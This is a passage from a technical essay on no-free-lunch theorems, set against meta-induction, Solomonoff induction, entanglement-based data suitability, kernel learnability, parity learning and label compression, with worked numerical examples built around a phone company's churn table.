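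Suppose the only two methods are "always 1" and "always 0", and there are 1,000 rounds. If loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, each method loses 500 on average over all sequences, and so does the forecaster who mixes them. But the forecaster's loss is never more than 18.6 above that of "always 1", and it is at least 981 lower on the sequence of all 0s. Because the averages are equal, the forecaster must do slightly worse than "always 1" on many sequences. Wolpert doubts that this kind of advantage is a reason to prefer a method, and says that under the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory it isn't.

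Schurz replies that the even average ignores the only worlds in which intelligent prediction has a chance. If coin tosses decide every outcome, each method's success rate settles at one half. The even average therefore gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction has a higher long-run success rate than some other method, although there are uncountably many of them. Schurz accepts a small short-run regret in return for high success in orderly worlds and protection from heavy losses in disorderly ones.

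With the distance loss, all methods tie on the even average, so this protection doesn't worsen the average result, and the theorems are no argument against meta-induction. The reason to use it is that its users can't end up far behind any method they could have followed, which matters most to people who don't trust their own probabilities for the different worlds.

Wolpert also disputes the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Suppose someone has found six kinds of oatmeal bad and considers two rules for predicting the rest, "expect the more common verdict" and "expect the less common verdict". Cross-validation picks the first rule, and the opposite method picks the second. If the last two kinds are tasty, only the opposite method succeeds. Schurz agrees, but answers that the theorem covers only rivals whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once the opposite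 method is added to the pool, the weighted forecaster will catch up with it.

Meta-induction takes many rounds to catch up with the best available method. Schurz acknowledges that it can't succeed without competent candidates, so it supplements other learning methods and doesn't replace them.

Wolpert considers the bounds weak for real science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and rarely change them. Comparing fewer theories tightens the bound, which over 1,000 rounds is 0.034 per round with 10 theories and 0.023 with three. Infrequent changes do weaken it. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) gives the bound for losses of up to L, which grows in proportion to L. If the forecaster updates the weights only after every 100 rounds, each block counts as one round with a loss of up to 100. For 10 theories and 1,000 rounds, the bound then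 rises from 0.034 to 0.34 per round.

This is also why meta-induction doesn't help someone with a single new dataset before training. With no past outcomes, every method gets equal weight, and for one round and ten methods the bound is 1.07, which is more than the largest possible loss. A firm with 1,000 datasets could treat each one as a round and do nearly as well, on average, as the best single method, but that wouldn't guarantee anything about its next dataset.

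### A mixture of all programs

Schurz's forecaster competes with a list of methods that someone has drawn up. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed competing with every method that a computer can run, and Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits as follows:

1. Treat every program as a predictor, which gives a probability for the next bit after seeing the earlier ones. Let Pᵢ(x) be the product of the probabilities that program i gave to the bits of x that actually came.
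2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long the weight wᵢ = 2^(−ℓ). If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.
3. Add everything up: M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …
4. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Suppose, for example, that there are only two programs. One has weight 1/4 and always gives a 1 the probability 0.9. The other has weight 1/2 and always gives a 1 the probability 0.5. After ten 1s in a row, the first program holds 99.4% of the remaining weight, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.898.

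Solomonoff induction measures loss in bits. Giving probability 1/2 to what then happens costs one bit, giving it 1/4 costs two, and certainty costs nothing if it proves right. A predictor's total loss on x is then log₂(1/P(x)). Since M(x) is a sum that includes wᵢPᵢ(x), it can't be smaller than that term. So

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of program i + log₂(1/wᵢ) = loss of program i + ℓ.

The bound holds for every program and every sequence, and the extra term doesn't grow with the data. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. The mixture can therefore give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times. The guarantee is much weaker for long programs. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write out in full, so the bound guarantees little about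 how the mixture compares with it until the sequence is longer than that.

Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to labelled examples with two results, one much stronger than the other. For the first, which they call "extremely weak", they weight the yes/no target functions on a large domain in Solomonoff's way and hide the labels of a fixed number of inputs. A learner that guesses 1 for the hidden inputs whenever all the visible labels are 1 then has an average error below 1/2. The gain comes only from the target that labels every input 1, which keeps a fixed share of the weight however large the domain becomes.

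Their stronger result averages over no targets. The learner picks the simplest function that fits the training data, and tosses of a biased coin decide which inputs the training data include. For a large domain that is easy to describe, of which the learner sees a small part, its error on the other inputs is at most about

2 × (length of the target's description in bits) / (number of training examples),

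plus some constants. With a 500-bit target and 100,000 examples, that is 1%. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants to be around 100 to 500 bits, which adds some tenths of a percentage point each.

The coin tosses matter because a simple rule can fit a non-random sample and fail elsewhere. Suppose the label of each four-bit string is its first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight.

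Wolpert objects that work of this kind simply assumes a particular prior. This objection is fair for the first result, which is an average under Solomonoff's weights. The second result holds for each target separately, and the assumption is needed only when someone uses the result to expect a low error, because they must then believe that their own target has a short description.

### Putnam's argument

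A predictor is computable if a program can work out each of its predictions in finite time. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every pattern that a computer can produce. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the proof, which builds a sequence against any given computable predictor. Each step runs the predictor on the bits so far and adds a next bit to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less.

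The predictor loses at least one bit on every prediction. The sequence is computable, because the recipe for it is a program, and a rival that follows the recipe loses nothing. After a million bits, the predictor's regret is therefore at least a million. Adding the rival to the predictor's pool doesn't help, because the enlarged predictor is also computable and fails on a different sequence. The paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* adds that very simple predictors can learn sequences of any complexity, although none can learn them all.

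Solomonoff's mixture stays within a constant of every computable predictor, so it can't be computable. The obstacle is that some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no program can identify all of them. According to Sterkenburg, a computer can produce estimates that converge to the mixture's predictions, but it can't determine how close the current estimate is. To get an actual prediction, one has to stop the computation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program can follow the stopping rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

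Schurz avoids the argument by making a weaker claim. He compares the weighted forecaster only with methods whose predictions are available to it, and the rival that Putnam's recipe produces is not one of them.

### Programs that are short given what one already has

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure it relative to what the learner already has, including software, data and texts, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". To specify *Hamlet*, someone with no resources has to write out the full text. Someone with a decompression program can use a compressed copy, someone with an internet connection needs a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. In the same way, a short program can fetch a programming language, some published code and a few datasets, and assemble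 a modern predictor from them.

Formally, they let Solomonoff's programs read an extra tape that holds all this material. Their theorem is that, on any data,

regret against a rival ≤ information in the rival's code about the data that the learner lacks + a constant.

They measure the information by how many bits of loss the learner would save if it could also read the rival's code. The proof is short. Up to a constant, the rival does no better than Solomonoff induction given the rival's code, which in turn does no better than Solomonoff induction given both the rival's code and the learner's own material. The gap in loss between this last predictor and the learner is the saving defined above.

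The older bound depends on the length of the rival's program, so it can be much larger than the new one. A long string of random digits makes a rival's code very long, but the new bound stays small because the digits contain no information about the data. A rival whose code includes the outcomes of 10,000 coin tosses in the data can rightly beat the general learner by 10,000 bits.

Nobody can deliberately create such an advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a 100-bit program generates rivals at random, the rivals contain on average at most about 100 bits of information about any given data. The proof also implies that the chance of a rival containing 20 bits more than that is at most about one in a million.

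This gives a reason to prefer the rule f₁(x) = x to the cubic f₂ in the puzzle about the numbers 0 to 18. A simple program can settle on f₁ after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. A program could settle on f₂ that early only if its author had written the other examples into the code.

The theorem assumes unlimited computing, which leaves out much of what makes learning hard in practice. A real rival can do better without extra information by finding a pattern faster. For example, the digits of π follow a short formula but look random to a program that has too little time to discover it. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and data outside their analysis. They also concede that nobody can be sure their ideal predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be much better.

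### Sterkenburg's objections

Sterkenburg, writing a few months before Ebtekar and colleagues, objects to Solomonoff induction on three grounds. One is that its predictions depend on the choice of programming language. Programs in one general-purpose language can be translated into any other, so the lengths that two such languages assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant. But for any particular sequence, one can choose two languages that make the difference as large as one likes, and the resulting predictors need not agree even in the long run.

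Ebtekar and colleagues would put all the languages a learner has access to on the extra tape. This makes the choice less arbitrary for each learner, though learners with different libraries may still predict differently. The size of the constant also matters. Specifying the output at 0 among the nineteen possibilities takes 4.2 bits, so a constant of ten bits could cover any difference between f₁ and f₂ there. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a well-chosen reference computer keeps the constants small.

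Solomonoff's weights favour short programs, and admirers take the bound as proof of Occam's razor, the principle that simplicity is a good guide. Sterkenburg disputes this, noting that the same predictors have other definitions in which shortness plays no part. The bound holds because every program gets some weight. Ebtekar and colleagues largely agree, since any set of weights amounts to some notion of simplicity. They therefore argue from what a learner can reach instead.

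The remaining objection is to treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal that machine learning should approach. Because of Putnam's argument, no method that runs on a computer has the ideal's one special property. And every such method approximates some version of the ideal, given a suitable language and a limit on running time, so the advice to approximate it rules out none of them. Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to ask which data their method's inductive bias suits.

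Ebtekar and colleagues still see the ideal as a useful baseline, and cite work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others, who trained a neural network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. They add that this training data alone can't explain the network's success on inputs it hasn't seen, since the no free lunch theorem applies here too, so some bias in the network must have helped. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks favour simple rules and whether real data follow them.

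### What a practitioner can use

These bounds support general methods. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the weighted forecaster's limit over 1,000 rounds only from 0.034 to 0.048, so including an unlikely candidate reduces accuracy only slightly, though each one still takes computing time. Solomonoff's bound extends this to a learner that considers every program, whose total loss exceeds each rival's by at most a fixed amount that depends on the rival.

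The phone company could run its ten methods side by side and reweight them each month, when it learns who left. But each month's customers count as only one round because their results arrive together. The guaranteed upper limit on the gap with the best method is therefore 0.31 after a year and 0.14 after five years.

The company can't calculate anything useful from these results for a new table before training. The information that a rival's code holds about the table is not computable, and the weighted forecaster has no record to work from. Even a long record would only limit how far the forecaster's loss could exceed the best candidate's. If the best of the ten methods has an average loss of 0.30, a mixture with a loss of 0.33 is well within the bound.

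## The view that suitability can be computed from the data

The guarantees so far use almost nothing from the phone company's table. The finite-class formula uses only the number of rows and rules, and the weighted forecaster uses a record of past predictions. Other researchers look for properties of the data that are measurable before training and show whether a given network will do well. This doesn't contradict the no free lunch theorems, because requiring such a property rules out most target functions. But the property has to hold for the source of the data, and the company has only a sample from it.

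### Entanglement between features

Alexander and colleagues study networks that combine neighbouring features first. Their theorem covers a network that joins features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then joins the pairs into fours, and continues until a single number is left. The sign of that number is the predicted label (+1 or −1). Each join passes on R numbers, where R is the network's width. The network uses multiplication where an ordinary network would use a nonlinear function.

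Their condition on the data is low entanglement, which takes four steps to compute:

1. Write each feature as a short list of numbers. A yes/no feature becomes (1, 0) for yes and (0, 1) for no.
2. Build the data tensor. A tensor is a table with any number of axes, here one per feature, so four yes/no features give a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 table with 16 cells. Each cell holds the probability of that combination of answers, times the average label of the rows that have it.
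3. Choose a partition, which splits the features into two groups. Lay the tensor out as a matrix, with a row for each combination of answers in one group and a column for each combination in the other.
4. Find the singular values of the matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, in each of which all the rows are multiples of one row, and the singular values are the sizes of these patterns. Square them and divide by their total to get shares ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The entanglement is −(ρ₁ ln ρ₁ + ρ₂ ln ρ₂ + …).

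One pattern gives an entanglement of 0, and r patterns of equal size give ln r. If the two groups of features are independent of each other once the label is known, the entanglement is at most ln 2.

Suppose a table has four yes/no columns. Columns 1 and 2 are separate coin tosses, column 3 always copies column 1, and column 4 always copies column 2. The label is +1 if columns 1 and 2 agree and −1 if they don't. Splitting the columns down the middle gives this matrix:

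| | 3, 4 = yes, yes | 3, 4 = yes, no | 3, 4 = no, yes | 3, 4 = no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 = yes, yes | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 = yes, no | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 = no, yes | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 2 = no, no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

All four singular values are 1/4, so the entanglement is ln 4, or about 1.39, the most that a matrix of this size can have. Reordering the columns changes nothing about the customers, but if we put them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and split down the middle again, only two rows and two columns of the new matrix have nonzero entries. One of these rows is the negative of the other, so the matrix contains a single pattern and the entanglement is 0.

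The theorem concerns the splits that match the tournament, which Alexander and colleagues call canonical partitions. Each sets a block of neighbouring features (a half, a quarter, an eighth, down to a single feature) against all the others. A block communicates with the rest of the network through only R numbers, so the network's own tensor can have at most R patterns across such a split, and its entanglement is at most ln R. To measure how badly a network fits, scale its tensor and the data tensor to length 1 and take the distance between them for the best possible weights. For a misfit ε of at most 1/4, the theorem has two halves:

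- If some choice of weights brings the misfit down to ε, the entanglement under every canonical partition is at most ln R + 2ε ln D + 2√(2ε), where D is the number of rows or columns in the matrix, whichever is smaller.
- If the entanglement under every canonical partition is at most ε² ln R / (8N − 12), where N is the number of features, some choice of weights brings the misfit down to ε.

In the four-column example, a network of width 2 has a misfit of 0.77 before the reordering, although the first half of the theorem guarantees only a misfit above about 0.04. After the reordering, a network of that width can fit the data perfectly.

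Alexander and colleagues describe their condition as necessary and sufficient, but the necessary part is much weaker than the sufficient part. For 2,048 yes/no features, a width of 1,000 and a misfit of 0.01, the necessary part rules out a fit if the entanglement across the middle is above about 21. The sufficient part guarantees a fit only if the entanglement is below about 0.00000004 under every canonical partition. The necessary part still excludes nearly all conceivable data, because a tensor picked at random has an average entanglement of at least 708 across the middle. The gap between the two parts narrows if more than the entanglement is known. If all but the R largest singular values are negligible under every partition, a good fit exists even when the entanglement is near ln R.

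A network can also fit poorly in the theorem's sense without making many mistakes. In the original column order, a network of width 1 can ignore columns 3 and 4, code yes as +1 and no as −1, and multiply columns 1 and 2. The sign of its output is right for every customer. It counts as a poor fit because the theorem limits the overall size of the network's tensor and uses a loss that rewards large correct outputs. Under that limit, the width-1 network outputs ±1/4 where a perfect fit would output ±1/2. The entanglement is high because columns 3 and 4 copy columns 1 and 2, but the copies don't affect the label.

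### Estimating entanglement and reordering the columns

The data tensor depends on the true probabilities and labels, which nobody knows. Alexander and colleagues show that the average over a labelled sample can stand in for it, with high probability, if the number of rows is at least

8 ln(2/δ) / (ε² × the squared length of the data tensor),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. In the four-column example the squared length is 1/4, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5% this comes to about 11,800 rows. For 30 independent fair coin-toss columns that determine the label, the squared length is 2⁻³⁰ and the formula asks for about three trillion rows. The test therefore suits data whose features are strongly related. Its computing time grows with the number of features times the cube of the number of rows, so 10,000 rows with 32 features take on the order of 30 trillion steps.

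To test whether the theory applies to ordinary networks, Alexander and colleagues swapped randomly chosen positions in recordings of spoken words. As the number of swaps grew, the entanglement rose and the accuracy of three kinds of locally connected network fell. Shuffling would not have affected boosted trees, which can split on the columns in any order. In this sense, suitability depends on both the data and the learning method.

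They then tried to undo the damage by reordering the columns. Searching for the order with the lowest entanglement takes too long, so they replaced entanglement with the sum of the absolute correlations between features on opposite sides of a split, which tracked entanglement closely on the shuffled recordings (a correlation of 0.974). The method divides the features into two equal halves with as little correlation between them as possible, then divides each half in the same way, down to single features. In the four-column example, columns 1 and 3 have a correlation of 1, as do columns 2 and 4, and all other pairs have 0, so the method finds the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Finding the exact best split is also hard, but good approximate algorithms exist, and the method ran on audio with 50,000 features.

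| Network | Original recordings | Shuffled | Shuffled, then reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4 (recurrent) | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

Reordering more than tripled the accuracy of the first two networks, but no network recovered half of its original accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that their theory leaves out other useful properties of sound, for example that a word stays the same word when it starts a little later.

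The method also helped on three tables whose columns have no natural order. It raised the convolutional network from 82.5% to 91.2% on a table of DNA sequences, and S4 from 82.5% to 89.7% on one of handwritten digits. Boosted trees reached 96% and 91% on the same two tables. The reordering uses only the inputs, so the phone company could run it on customers whose decisions it doesn't yet know. For the same reason, it can't detect which relations between columns matter for the label.

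### Learnability

Kernels offer a way to predict the error itself. If a network is very wide and starts from suitable random weights, its weights hardly move during training, and it predicts almost exactly as a kernel method does, with a kernel determined by the network's design. For a given source of inputs, every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Any target is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions, the average product of any two is 0, and the average square of each is 1. The smaller an eigenfunction's eigenvalue, the more examples a kernel method needs to learn it.

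Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure how well a kernel method learns a target by a quantity called learnability. This is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the target and the function learned from n examples, with the target scaled so that its average square is 1. For an eigenfunction, learnability lies between 0 (nothing learned) and 1 (fully learned). They prove a conservation law, which states that the learnabilities over any complete set of building blocks add up to exactly n, or to less than n if the method uses a ridge penalty, which discourages it from fitting the data too closely. A kernel can therefore get better at some targets only by getting worse at others.

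Suppose a table has eight yes/no columns, so there are 256 possible rows and 256 building blocks. If the kernel's spectrum is flat (all eigenvalues are equal), the kernel gives any two different rows a similarity of zero. After training on 64 examples, the model returns the stored label for those 64 rows and 0 for the other 192, so each building block has a learnability of 64/256 = 1/4.

For other spectra, Simon and colleagues compute the learnability Lᵢ of the building block with eigenvalue λᵢ as

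Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where the number κ is chosen to make all the learnabilities add up to n. With noise-free labels and no ridge penalty, the predicted squared error on new draws is

n / (n − sum of the Lᵢ²) × sum of (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the weight of building block i in the target. The eigenvalues describe the kernel and the inputs, and the labels come in only through the vᵢ. Unlike the conservation law, these formulas aren't rigorous. They assume that the building blocks can be treated as independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution.

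For the flat spectrum, the formula gives 4/3 × (3/4)² = 0.75, which is what the method that stores labels should get, because it has no error on a quarter of the rows and an error of 1 on the rest. Now suppose that 16 of the 256 building blocks have an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 240 have 0.01. With 64 examples, the learnabilities are about 0.96 for the 16 and 0.20 for the others. The predicted error is 0.002 for a target made of one of the 16, and 1.03 for a target made of one of the others. The second error is worse than the kernel would get with no examples, when it always answers 0, because the kernel wrongly fits part of the target with the blocks that have the larger eigenvalue.

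Simon and colleagues call the conservation law a stronger version of Wolpert's theorem because it averages over only 256 building blocks instead of all possible targets. It is also narrower, because it covers only kernel methods of this type. The two results are closely related. If all 256 rows are equally likely and the 64 examples are different rows, the seen rows contribute exactly 64 to the total, because without a ridge penalty the method reproduces their labels. The unseen rows therefore contribute 0 in total, so outside the training set, a kernel's gains on some building blocks are offset by its losses on others.

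The predictions matched real networks well in the cases that Simon and colleagues tried. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial problems and on two-class tasks from collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. The measured errors followed the predicted curves as the training set grew. When they repeated one experiment with narrower networks, the match stayed good down to 20 units per layer.

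Simon and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues and the vᵢ for the image tasks from a large labelled sample, so using the formula on a new dataset to predict the error for a small training set may take more labels than the training itself. The calculation also requires a table of similarities between all pairs of examples. For 50,000 examples, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and finding its eigenvalues takes on the order of 10¹⁴ steps.

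### Learning curves from simpler statistics

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way to avoid computing the table of similarities. They consider kernels that don't change when the data are rotated, including those of wide fully connected networks. They start from the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together and gives the directions in which the data vary most. The building blocks are approximately polynomials in the positions along these directions. Each eigenvalue is approximately a product of the variances along them, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

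Suppose the variance is 0.5 along the main direction and 0.05 along another. The building block that squares the position along the main direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the constant for degree 2. The block that multiplies the two positions has an eigenvalue of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 times the same constant. The kernel therefore needs fewer examples to learn the first block than the second, and one can work this out from the unlabelled data.

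For invented targets built from such polynomials, the covariance matrix is enough to predict the learning curve (the error at each training set size). For real labels, Karkada and colleagues also had to break the target down into polynomials using labelled examples, so "raw data statistics" includes the labels. Their predictions agreed well with the results of kernel methods on several collections of photographs. They also trained ordinary networks whose internal features change during training, and found that the time to learn each polynomial was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. In the example, the square would take about a third as long to learn as the product.

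The approximation is exact only in certain limits and for data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which natural photographs resemble well enough. It got worse as Karkada and colleagues moved to simpler data, from photographs to house numbers, then handwritten digits, then tables, so it is least reliable for tables like the phone company's.

Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, derive formulas for kernel methods on Gaussian data that become exact as the number of features d grows. They let the variance in the j-th direction shrink in proportion to j^(−α), so a larger α means more unequal directions. If all directions have equal variance, learning the degree-m part of a target takes on the order of dᵐ examples. If α is between 0 and 1 and the target depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, it takes on the order of d^(m(1 − α)).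 With 1,000 features, m = 2 and α = 0.5, that is a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants. Two tables with the same number of columns can therefore need very different amounts of data, partly because their covariance matrices differ.

All these predictions treat the network as a kernel method. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that this leaves out feature learning, the way real networks adapt their internal features to the task. Kernel theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs, so high predicted learnability is stronger evidence of success than low predicted learnability is of failure.

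### Parity functions

Researchers often test these theories on parity functions. If each input is coded as +1 or −1, the parity of a chosen set of inputs is their product, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. A parity is easy to write down, but looking at inputs one at a time doesn't reveal which ones matter unless the others are already known.

Simon and colleagues use the conservation law to show how poorly a kernel that rotations don't affect learns the full parity, which is the parity of all d inputs, when d is odd. Such a kernel learns parities of 1 input at least as well as parities of 3, parities of 3 at least as well as parities of 5, and so on up to d. The learnabilities of these 2ᵈ⁻¹ parities add up to at most n, the number of training examples, so the full parity has a learnability of at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹ and a squared error of at least (1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹)². With 21 inputs and 100,000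 examples, the error is at least about 0.82, compared with 1 for always answering 0. Reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible rows.

Networks that learn features do better than a kernel of this type on parities of a few inputs. When all combinations of the d inputs are equally likely, the kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a parity of k of them, while a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs about dᵏ⁻¹, ignoring slower-growing factors. For k = 2 and d = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100.

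### Alignment before training

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, ask whether gradient descent can learn a target that the untrained network doesn't correlate with at all. For each unit in the network, they multiply the unit's output by the correct label, average over the inputs, square the result, and average again over random starting weights. The initial alignment is the largest value that any unit reaches.

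They prove their theorem for targets on n inputs of ±1, all combinations equally likely, as n grows. Suppose that the alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Add irrelevant inputs to the target, so that there are somewhat more than n in total, for example n^1.1. Then gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients can't do noticeably better than guessing, for any fully connected network whose size and training time are limited to some power of n. The argument goes like this:

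1. Any yes/no target is a weighted sum of parities. An untrained unit with a common bent function correlates measurably with every parity of a few inputs. If the alignment is negligible, the target must therefore consist almost entirely of parities of many inputs.
2. The starting weights are random in the same way for every input. The network can't favour some inputs over others, so it would have to learn the target equally well if someone rearranged the inputs.
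3. Because of the irrelevant inputs, two random rearrangements of the target depend on largely different inputs and are almost uncorrelated. The noisy gradient then looks almost the same for all of them and doesn't lead towards the right one.

Anyone with a labelled sample can estimate the alignment by running an untrained network many times, with new starting weights each time. This takes little compute because the network is never trained. Abbe and colleagues tried this on three pairs of classes from a collection of small photographs: cats and dogs, birds and deer, and frogs and trucks. When two pairs differed clearly in alignment, a small convolutional network trained on them also differed clearly in accuracy. Three pairs are not much evidence, and the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks.

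They also trained a two-layer network on three targets, each a function of 100 inputs of ±1. It learned the majority vote of all the inputs but did badly on a parity of 3 inputs, whose estimated alignment was about a twentieth of the majority vote's. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because the alignment of a parity of 3 inputs shrinks only like a power of 1/n, and a network with enough data and training time learns the parity. According to their theory, the alignment of a parity of k inputs is on the order of n⁻ᵏ or less, which would make the true ratio 1/10,000 or smaller. The estimate of a twentieth is therefore probably mostly sampling noise.

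This noise limits what the phone company could learn from the measurement. With 10,000 rows, chance alone produces a squared correlation of about 1/10,000 if the unit's outputs are typically around 1 in size, so the company couldn't tell a true alignment of one in a million from zero. It could detect a large alignment, but that would only show that some unit already predicts the label slightly better than guessing, not that training will end with a low error.

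### The full parity and the starting weights

The 2022 proof needs the padding with irrelevant inputs. Rearranging the inputs of the full parity doesn't change it, so step 3 doesn't work for it. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) settles this case for two-layer networks, and the answer depends on how the starting weights are chosen.

If every starting weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, gradient descent learns the full parity perfectly in a reasonable time, because each hidden unit's weighted sum determines the parity. With four inputs and weights that are all +1, for example, the sum is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when none, one, two, three or four of the inputs are −1, and the parity is +1, −1, +1, −1 or +1 respectively. With mixed weights, the sum gives the number of inputs that disagree with their weights, which determines the parity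 up to a sign that is fixed for the unit. The output layer only has to combine enough units to reproduce the alternation between +1 and −1.

With Gaussian starting weights, the more usual choice, this count can no longer be read from the sum. Abbe and colleagues prove that the same kind of network, trained with a particular loss, then stays within an exponentially small margin of guessing unless it trains for an exponentially long time. In their experiments with 50 inputs and a deeper network, adding a little Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights lowered the accuracy, and adding more prevented learning. The network also failed to learn when its starting weights were picked from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

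The full parity also shows that meeting the entanglement condition does little to establish that training will succeed. The parity's data tensor is a product with one factor for each input, so the entanglement is 0 under every partition, and a tournament network of width 1 can represent the parity exactly. Abbe and colleagues prove that training fails for a different, fully connected network. Such a network can also represent the full parity, but training from Gaussian weights doesn't find it.

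For the 2024 proof, Abbe and colleagues replaced initial alignment with gradient alignment, the average squared difference between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on coin-toss labels, both taken at the starting weights. If it is exponentially small, the network can't do better than guessing in a reasonable time. The proof covers any distribution of inputs and any network whose last layer is a plain weighted sum, so it needs no padding and no assumption that all inputs are equally likely, but it does require a loss equal to minus the label times the output. They have no proof for the hinge loss, which is more common in practice and which they used in the experiments with the deeper network. For that loss, they only measured the gradient alignment of a single unit, and found that it was still small after the unit had trained for a few steps on random labels.

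## Do real datasets share a structure that neural networks favour?

Entanglement and alignment describe one dataset at a time, so a company has to measure them again for every table. This would be unnecessary if most real datasets shared a structure that neural networks favour. Wilson's defence of large networks rests on the claim that networks tend to learn simple rules and that real data tend to follow such rules. If that's true, the uniform average over all target functions has little bearing on practice, and it could be reasonable to choose a general method before seeing a dataset.

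*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson, 2024) makes the main case that real datasets share a structure neural networks favour. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. A million 1s in a row have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about a million bits long, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. The chance that random bits can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which is below one in 500,000 for k = 20.

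### Compressing the labels

No method can find the shortest program for every dataset, but any compression that works gives an upper limit on its length. To compress labels, you can use any classifier that outputs probabilities. A standard technique called arithmetic coding spends log₂(1/p) bits on a label to which the classifier gave probability p. That is 0.15 bits if p was 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it was 0.1. Whoever decompresses the labels already has the inputs but also needs the classifier, so the total is

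bits for the labels + bits for the classifier + bits for the decompression program.

Suppose the phone company has 100,000 rows and exactly half of the customers left. Writing the labels out directly takes 100,000 bits. If a network reduces this to 50,000 bits, and the network itself takes 5,000 bits and the program 20,000, the total is 75,000 bits. If the labels were coin tosses, the probability of compressing them that far would be less than 10⁻⁷⁵⁰⁰.

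Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. They first balanced the classes, because labels that are 90% one class compress to under half their size even without using the inputs. To keep the description of each network short, they let training move the weights only along 250 to 2,000 random directions and rounded the result. A network with two hidden layers of 192 units compressed the labels of most tables to well below their uncompressed size. A nine-layer convolutional network did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

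The decompression program took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. A balanced two-class table with fewer rows than that can't pass the test, even if its labels follow a simple rule. Goldblum and colleagues say their limits are probably very loose and that real data are simpler than they can prove.

They also turned the argument round into a theorem of their own. Suppose that n labels are drawn evenly at random from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

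average loss in bits ≥ log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is that a classifier with a lower loss would compress the labels further than random labels allow. With 100,000 coin-toss labels, a classifier that fits into 5,000 bits has a loss of at least about 0.95 bits per label, and guessing has a loss of 1. Wolpert's theorem concerns inputs that the learner hasn't seen. This one concerns the fit to the data themselves, and it rules out a good fit for any classifier that is short compared with the data.

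Standard image networks can still fit random labels, as Zhang and colleagues found. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes a rule of about 166,000 bits, and a network with a million 32-bit weights has room for 32 million. This result is compatible with a bias towards simplicity, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against one. Such a bias is only a preference among rules that fit the data, and no simple rule fits random labels, so the network ends up with a complicated one. The experiment does show that the bias isn't a hard limit, so we can't conclude that data were simple just because a network fitted them.

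Label compression shows that the labels in these datasets are far from random, and Wolpert never claimed otherwise. Boosted trees also output probabilities, so they could have been used as the compressor just as well. The result is therefore evidence about the data, and other experiments are needed to show that neural networks in particular favour this kind of data.

Goldblum and colleagues also compressed unlabelled data with an ordinary file compressor. A set of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 when shuffled, and a set of speech recordings compressed to 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 9.7 when shuffled. These results do not affect Wolpert's theorem, which averages only over the labels.

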